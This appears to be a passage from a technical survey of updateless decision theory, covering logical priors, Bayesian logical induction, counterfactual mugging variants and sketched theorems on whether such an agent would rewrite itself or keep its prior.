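Demski and colleagues make a similar argument with a biased coin, and use it to suggest how an agent might cope with a terrible prior. Every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before Omega tosses the coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. If ten practice tosses all land heads, the chance of heads on the next toss is 11/12.

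- If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, paying loses about 83 cents on average, and the agent should refuse. In general, it should pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11.
- If Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen, the practice tosses make no difference. The agent should pay, as it would with a fair coin.

UDT gets both cases right without any special rule. Let φ be the statement that the agent's policy responds to observation *o*₁ in a certain way. Its expected utility is

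$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \varphi] = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \varphi)\, \mathbb{E}[u \mid \varphi, o],$$

where *o* runs over everything the agent might observe. If its response to *o*₁ has almost no effect on the other terms or on the probabilities of the observations, only the *o*₁ term matters to the choice. The agent then acts as if it had updated on *o*₁.

If this also worked for computations, an agent with a bad early prior would still act on most of what it later worked out. Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to make it work. The prior would have to include sensible beliefs about how the agent's later conclusions relate to the truth, and an arbitrary set of early probabilities might not include any. It is also unclear what should count as an observation when the agent is only thinking.

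### A belief state too long to name

Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's entire list of beliefs as its observation, because thinking can change any of them. A policy then gives an action for every possible list. To compare policies, the agent needs probabilities for the lists it might have later, but at any time an inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences. A sentence that states all those probabilities is far longer than any sentence on the list, so the inductor has not yet assigned it one. Even with 1,000 sentences and probabilities rounded to the nearest hundredth, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁴ possible lists.

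Eisenstat's unpublished remedy, which Demski and colleagues explain, is *Bayesian logical induction*. It starts with a logical inductor whose prices are propositionally coherent. A sentence is *small* if the inductor has actually priced it by day *n*, and *large* otherwise. The set of small sentences must grow so fast that no efficient trader can profit from the prices of large ones. Eisenstat can then set the prices of large sentences freely without losing any of the inductor's guarantees.

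Let *Q*ₙ be the original inductor's price list on day *n*, *r* a possible list written out in full, and *r*(φ) the price of φ on that list. The new inductor *P* has to meet four constraints:

1. For small sentences, *P*ₙ uses the prices in *Q*ₙ, rounded so that there are only finitely many possible lists.
2. If *P*ₙ learns that the list on some later day will be *r*, it adopts the prices in *r*. In symbols, *P*ₙ(φ | *Q*ₘ = *r*) = *r*(φ) for *m* > *n*.
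3. If it learns the lists for several later days, it adopts the latest.
4. Its current price for each sentence equals the average of the possible prices for the next day, weighted by their probabilities:

$$P_{n-1}(\varphi) = \sum_{r} P_{n-1}(Q_n = r)\, r(\varphi).$$

Suppose "even" now costs 50 cents, and tomorrow's price will be either 80 or 40 cents. The balance equation gives the higher price a probability of 1/4, since 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. When tomorrow's list arrives, the agent updates on it in the ordinary way and adopts its prices. The inductor revises its prices by a different method, but ordinary updating of *P* on the new list gives the same prices.

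In the mugging, suppose the agent is sure that tomorrow's list will settle whether the digit is even, so "even" will cost either nothing or $1. The balance equation gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. The two possible lists can then stand in for the two sides of Omega's coin, and the agent can ask what it should do given each list.

The constraints also allow a useless solution, in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. The balance equation then holds automatically, because the average contains only today's list. But the agent gave probability zero to any change in price, so it cannot update on one. Worlds in which it computes the digit have no weight, so its policy for them does not affect expected utility.

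The agent's small beliefs probably allow for some change, so they conflict with its large beliefs. An ordinary logical inductor can tolerate this conflict because its large beliefs never have to be sensible. Bayesian logical induction is supposed to make large beliefs sensible, and Demski and colleagues conclude that it needs further constraints. They also sketch a version that avoids rounding by grouping very similar price lists, but this does not address the conflict.

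### The 2023 attempt and the conditions added since

Soto and Demski tried to build a complete decision rule in 2023, during a summer fellowship run by PIBBSS, an organization that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. They wanted to find an algorithm that satisfied an informal list of properties and to learn which of those properties conflict. *Retrospective*, Nora and Dusan's review of the fellowship, reports that the algorithm had many of the desired properties but lacked some important ones.

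Demski and colleagues are more critical, concluding that the extra conditions made it possible to specify a version of UDT, but not a very good one, and that the work did not prove an agent would want to keep it. Soto came to think that the framework left one parameter free: what the agent should update on. The logical inductor gave the agent a way to learn, but did not determine what learned information it should use when choosing a policy.

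In 2025, Demski and colleagues proposed adding two conditions to Bayesian logical induction. One is *real-value coherence*, which covers quantities as well as sentences. If the agent expects one calculation to yield 3 and another to yield 4, it must expect their sum to be 7. The other, which Soto suggested, is *universal instantiation*. An agent that gives a general claim a probability of 0.95 must give at least 0.95 to each of its cases, however large the sentence.

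UDT needs such links because it must evaluate statements like "when my beliefs are exactly this list, I pay". That statement is large because it contains a whole belief state, and no trader has ever bet on it. But the agent may well believe the smaller statement that paying Omega costs $100 whatever its beliefs are at the time. Universal instantiation would extend that belief to the particular list. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would be enough to adapt UDT 1.0, but they have no proof and call their account preliminary.

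### Beliefs that answer questions

The fifth post in the *UDT1.01* series, from 2024, handles the size problem differently. An early belief state cannot list an answer to every question that a later self might ask, so the post replaces the list with a program that works out each answer when asked. A standard inductor cannot work out answers one at a time, because its traders can use the price of any sentence when they bet on another, so the agent has to find all the prices together. The agent also has to know how much money each trader has left, which is impossible to check if the trader may be betting on infinitely many sentences.

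The post solves both problems with an imaginary hotel that has infinitely many floors, where sentences with *n* symbols are on floor *n*. A trader betting on a sentence can use only prices from that floor or below, on that day or earlier. The agent therefore has to solve at most 20 × 5 = 100 finite problems to price a 20-symbol sentence on day 5. The trader carries its money up from the ground floor and decides on each floor how much to bet, how much to leave there and how much to take higher. Each floor has its own budget, so the trader can never overspend.

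*UDT1.01* gives the early self thinking time in proportion to the length of the question, because longer questions take longer to read. The quadrillionth digit of pi is a thousand times further out than the trillionth, but an agent asked about it gets only about a quarter more time. This is far too little to compute the digit, so the agent pays Omega. If Omega makes its offer about the parity of 206,892,346, the agent immediately sees that the number is even and keeps its money.

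This separates obvious facts from hard ones in a way that depends on notation. If Omega names the billionth position by saying "1 + 1 + 1" and so on for months, the agent has time to compute the digit and refuses. The post accepts this result, though it is odd that the agent treats the same digit differently depending on how Omega states the digit's position. One reader thought the amount of computation was irrelevant, and that the agent should ask whether Omega had worked out the digit before making the offer and would really have paid.

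*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the post before it, discusses which earlier self's beliefs the agent should use. The agent can't consult the self it would have been if pi were different, because no objective fact determines what that self would believe. When an action matters because of its effects in other possible worlds, the post recommends using the beliefs of the most recent self that could still commit and did not yet know how things would turn out. A later self would see no reason to commit, and an earlier one would prefer to wait and learn more.

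Waiting is usually better because the later self has more information, but the agent loses something by waiting if a simple opponent can see a commitment made now but can't predict what a cleverer later self will do. The rule would at least keep the agent from relying on an inductor's first prices. It is easiest to apply when the answer arrives all at once. If the price of "even" rises from 50 cents to 70 and then to 95 as evidence builds up, there is no clear last day on which the agent did not know.

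*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* says that the hotel construction was not quite enough to use a logical inductor in the new decision rule. The contents page of *UDT1.01* assigns the full algorithm to the eighth of ten planned posts, but lists only the first five.

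## Would an agent keep its logical prior?

The main argument for a fixed logical prior is that an agent without one would want to rewrite itself. Slepnev's AI, for example, builds a successor that pays Omega even after computing the digit. The argument works only if an agent with a fixed prior would not also want to rewrite itself. When a critic in *In defense of open minded UDT* assumed this, Demski replied that it was only a conjecture. The following year, Demski and colleagues sketched proofs of it for several versions of UDT.

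### Rewiring that makes no difference

In one version of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $10 after heads and pays $100 after tails if the agent would have paid after heads. With a fair coin, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that expects to refuse when asked would therefore give up to $45 beforehand to use a switch that rewires it to pay.

An agent that follows UDT 1.1 doesn't need the switch, because it can pretend to press it and then pay when Omega asks. Demski and colleagues generalise this trick by turning any policy that includes self-modification into an *effective policy*. The effective policy replaces each self-modifying action with one that looks the same from outside, and it includes the responses that the modification would have forced. They then assume *Policy Fairness*, which means that the agent's prior gives two policies the same expected utility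 if they have the same effective policy.

The theorem is that, given Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof takes a few lines. Let π_m be any self-modifying policy and eff(π_m) its effective policy. An effective policy contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy, and fairness gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p[u \mid \pi^* = \pi_m] = \mathbb{E}_p[u \mid \pi^* = \mathrm{eff}(\pi_m)].$$

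Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good rival that modifies nothing. The agent may still be indifferent between the two.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since an environment could reward agents for changing their design. A fair problem may punish an agent for walking east, because the agent could walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. The fairness assumption excludes the case that worried Dai in 2009, where Omega edits the agent's code and the result depends on where the program stores a digit, so the theorem doesn't answer his objection.

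The agent must also believe that the problem is fair, and with an early logical prior it might not. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.9 that Omega will recognise a rewired agent as one that pays, but only 0.6 that it will recognise an unmodified agent that would pay. Pressing the switch is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × $100 − $5 = $40, and pretending to press it is worth $25. Because the agent hasn't worked out what Omega's program does, it rewires itself even if the program would treat the two alike.

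The theorem places no conditions on the prior apart from fairness, so an agent with an absurd prior would be as content to keep it as an agent with a sensible one. The result can therefore show that a prior is worth keeping only by that prior's own standards.

Demski's critic thinks there is no other standard. The critic cites work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein on agents that value beliefs by how well they expect to decide with them. Such an agent generally ranks its own beliefs highest. For example, suppose an agent gives "even" a probability of 1/2, and its penalty is its squared error. It expects a penalty of 0.25 if it keeps 1/2 and 0.41 if it switches to 0.9. Demski answers that this covers only alternatives the agent can write out in full. The same agent expects no penalty if it adopts whatever a reliable calculation reports, although it can't yet say what number that will be.

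That reply gives the agent a reason to use the calculation, but not necessarily a reason to discard its prior. For a plain bet, the policy the prior favours already uses the calculation's result. In the mugging, an agent that let the calculation replace its prior would lose the $45. Demski also points out that the agent may be unable to plan a response to every set of beliefs it might later have, which would make adopting the new beliefs easier than treating them as observations.

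Demski and colleagues have a different complaint about their theorem, which is that no earlier self has to trust a later one, because UDT 1.1 fixes the whole policy in a single computation. Even if the agent repeats the computation at every decision, it isn't reasoning about what its other selves will do. They want a result that satisfies the *Vingean Principle*, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff stated in 2013: an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski makes the same point about reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let an agent look up the result of any computation, including its own. Trust is easy for an agent with such an oracle because it can foresee everything the other agent will do.

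### Trusting a later self

UDT 1.0 is a better test because it chooses each response separately, while unsure of the others. In problems like the one with the red and green buttons, it fails to coordinate its two presses and would gain by modifying itself to do so. Demski and colleagues can rule out these cases by assuming that if the agent judges a policy to be at least as good as its own, it also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own. UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers to modify itself. But they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

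Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion from five narrower assumptions. Suppose the agent is making a choice now and could rewire itself to make a particular move later.

- **Limited Self-Modification:** each rewiring changes the response to one other observation, and can't force a further rewiring.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire, given that the later self would make that move anyway.
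- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** call the best combination of a present and a later action the best pair. Knowing only that its later self will make the later move of the best pair, the agent expects at least as much as the best pair is actually worth under its prior.
- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the later move its later self finds best on its own is the one that belongs to the best pair.
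- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what the rule will recommend.

The proof uses them in turn:

1. By fairness, the rewiring is worth no more than the best pair, because pretending to rewire and then making the forced move is itself one of the pairs.
2. By faith, the best pair is worth no more than acting well now and knowing that the later self will make the matching move, whatever it is.
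3. By coordination, the matching move is the one the later self would choose for itself.
4. The agent already knows that its later self will choose this way, so the condition in step 2 adds nothing to what it believes.

So the rewiring is worth no more than the best ordinary action available now. The agent reaches this conclusion without predicting its later move, as the Vingean Principle requires.

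### Beliefs about computations not yet run

Faith in Joint Argmax is the most demanding assumption, though this isn't obvious. Suppose the later self will go left or right, and under the prior left is worth $10 and right is worth $4. The agent hasn't made this comparison, and thinks the better move is equally likely to be worth $10 or $6, so it expects $8 from leaving the choice to its later self. If it then evaluates rewiring itself to go left, it calculates a value of $10, so it rewires itself to do what it would have done anyway. Demski and colleagues compare their assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They consider this close to a violation of the Vingean Principle.

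Action Coordination requires the agent to be certain, before running either of two different searches, that both will give the same answer. This is false in the button example, where an agent that expects its other press to be red does best to press red, although the best pair is green and green. Knowledge of Decision Procedure is more modest, since the agent could confirm it by reading its own code, but it still requires a prior developed enough to reflect what the code plainly implies. Both assumptions, and faith, also involve nested expectations, so the prior must assign sensible probabilities to statements about its own output. Demski and colleagues mention a framework by Christiano and others that permits this without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

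These theorems are sketches, and they concern ordinary uncertainty. Nobody has yet proved that an agent following UDT with a computable logical prior would keep that prior.

Partial results exist for agents with limited computing power. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a "limited tiling result" for decisions based on logical induction. The agent learns to trust its own choices, for a fixed number of steps, over those of any fast program that ignores the agent's beliefs. But utility there depends directly on the actions taken, which excludes predictors, so the result doesn't apply to mugging. An earlier proposal, *Probabilistic tiling preliminary attempt*, required a kind of certainty that logical inductors lack. As one commenter noted, they never become certain of a true sentence that their axioms neither prove nor disprove.

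*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript, extends the third theorem to an agent that may underestimate the best pair by some amount ε, and shows that such an agent prefers rewiring by at most ε. If the agent makes similar choices many times and sees the rewards, the average error shrinks to zero. One version needs no special assumptions about how the two choices interact, but the agent has to keep trying every combination of moves, though less and less often. According to the manuscript, an agent with only one decision can't use this method.

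A small average error is weak protection here, because an agent that overvalues rewiring by $10 in 100 rounds out of 10,000 has an average error of only 10 cents but 100 opportunities to rewrite itself. The manuscript also relies on the extra conditions that Demski and colleagues proposed for Bayesian logical induction, which they only conjectured would be enough. A later project of Demski's doesn't deal with updatelessness. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the project uses one logical inductor to represent human intellectual progress and another to represent AI progress, to study when one should trust the other.

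### A coin of unknown bias

An agent that keeps a poor prior needs a way to benefit from what it learns later, as ordinary UDT does in the mugging with a biased coin. If every bias is equally likely at first, the chance that the official flip lands heads after *h* heads in *n* practice flips is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

If Omega keeps the practice flips fixed and *P* is the chance of heads, paying is worth 100 × (1 − *P*) − 10 × *P* dollars.

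| Practice flips | Chance of heads | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | $45.00 |
| 8 heads in 8 | 9/10 | $1.00 |
| 9 heads in 9 | 10/11 | $0 |
| 10 heads in 10 | 11/12 | −$0.83 |
| 10 heads in 11 | 11/13 | $6.92 |

The agent is indifferent after nine heads in a row and refuses to pay after a tenth, but a single tail after that makes it pay again.

Now suppose Omega imagines a whole new session, with a new coin drawn from the same range of biases and new practice flips, and pays the $100 with the probability that the agent would hand over its $10 in such a session. The agent should then pay regardless of the flips it has seen. Among sessions with ten practice flips and an official flip of heads, one in six has ten practice heads. If the agent refuses in that case, it saves 83 cents on average but lowers Omega's average payment by $8.33, so the value of its policy falls from $45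 to $37.50. When Omega keeps the practice flips fixed, refusing after ten heads instead raises the policy's value by about 8 cents.

The evidence becomes irrelevant only if Omega lets the coin's bias vary when it imagines new flips. If Omega imagines new flips of the same coin, using its true bias, refusing after ten heads saves 83 cents on average and gives up only 76, exactly as when Omega keeps the original flips. This is because a coin that usually produces ten heads rarely lands tails in the official flip, so Omega rarely has to pay.

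### What Omega holds fixed about pi

For a digit of pi, a rough calculation can play the part of the practice flips. Suppose the agent has a quick program that reports the digit's parity correctly 95% of the time, and Omega asks for $10 if the digit is even and pays $100 if it is odd. When the digit is odd, Omega can either keep the program's report as it was or let the report change along with the digit. If the prior gives each parity a probability of 1/2, two of the agent's policies are worth the following:

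| Policy | Omega keeps the report | Omega lets the report change |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| Pay only if the report is "odd" | $47.25 | $2.25 |

The agent should act on its calculation in the case in the middle column and ignore it in the case in the right-hand column. If it doesn't know which Omega it faces, it should act on the report only if more than 95% sure that Omega keeps it. With a perfect program, the figures for the second policy become $50 and $0, and the policy becomes the plan Dai favored in 2009, which was to compute the digit and pay only if it is odd.

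How updateless the agent should be depends on what the predictor holds fixed, as *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues. An agent that keeps its logical prior can follow either Dai's plan or Slepnev's commitment to pay, but its prior has to assign a probability to each predictor.

The coin problem specifies the biases that Omega averages over, but the digit problem doesn't specify what the quick program would have reported if the digit were different. Omega therefore needs a rule for counterlogicals or a logical prior of its own. One reader of *In defense of open minded UDT* would avoid this by being updateless about physics but learning about logic in the ordinary way. That reader expected a formal version to satisfy something like Eventual Learning, but hadn't proved it.

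### Acting as if it had updated

In *Why and why not Bayesian updating* (2009), Dai looked for the conditions that justify updating. He started from a theorem in Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002), which derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from seven axioms. Dai singled out the axiom of *consequentialism*, under which an agent that has learned A chooses between two plans based only on what they lead to where A is true. Paying in counterfactual mugging violates this axiom, because the reason to pay lies in the worlds that the agent's observation has ruled out.

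Suppose there is one branch for each possible observation. According to Demski and colleagues, an updateless agent acts as if it had updated when its response has at most a negligible effect on the other branches and on how likely each branch is. The mugging fails the first part of this condition because paying changes what the agent receives in another branch. The letter that demands money fails the second part because a policy of paying changes how often letters arrive.

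When the condition holds, only the agent's own branch affects the comparison. Dai noticed that the agent then doesn't need the division in Bayes' rule. If the branch has a probability of 0.02 and two responses are worth $10 and $4 there, they contribute 20 cents and 8 cents to the total, so the $10 response ranks first, as it would after an update.

Whether an effect on other branches is negligible depends on the probability of the agent's own branch, which may be tiny. If that probability is one in a million and the agent's two responses differ by $10 there, the difference adds a thousandth of a cent to expected utility. A one-cent effect in a branch with probability 1/2 adds half a cent, 500 times as much. Every detail the agent remembers makes its exact situation less probable in advance, so it acts like an updating agent only if other branches hardly ever depend on what it does in that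 exact situation. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* separates an action's ordinary effects on the future from its effects on the past and on other branches, and adds a correction for commitments that a later self would undervalue. An agent that expects effects on the past and other branches to be rare can put a limit on how much they count.

Demski and colleagues sum up their condition by saying that a UDT agent behaves like an updating agent unless it thinks it has a good reason not to. Demski's critic had said much the same in 2024, and Demski objected that a reason found in the prior may not be a good one.

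This matters more for computations, where the condition is also harder to state. The condition requires a list of possible observations of which exactly one will occur, such as the belief states in Bayesian logical induction, and the agent's probabilities must be consistent across the list. If the prior gives 0.5 to "my calculation will output even" and 0.3 to "my calculation will output odd", the probabilities sum to 0.8 instead of 1, and the agent can't divide its estimate between the two outcomes.

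The prior must also reflect which computations the agent's choice doesn't affect. Paying Omega has no effect on pi, but an inductor's early beliefs could link the two by accident. Suppose the prior gives "odd" a probability of only 0.05 if the agent pays. Paying is then worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent refuses because it treats its own payment as evidence that the digit is even. Real-value coherence and universal instantiation, the two conditions that Demski and colleagues would add, don't by themselves rule out such a link.
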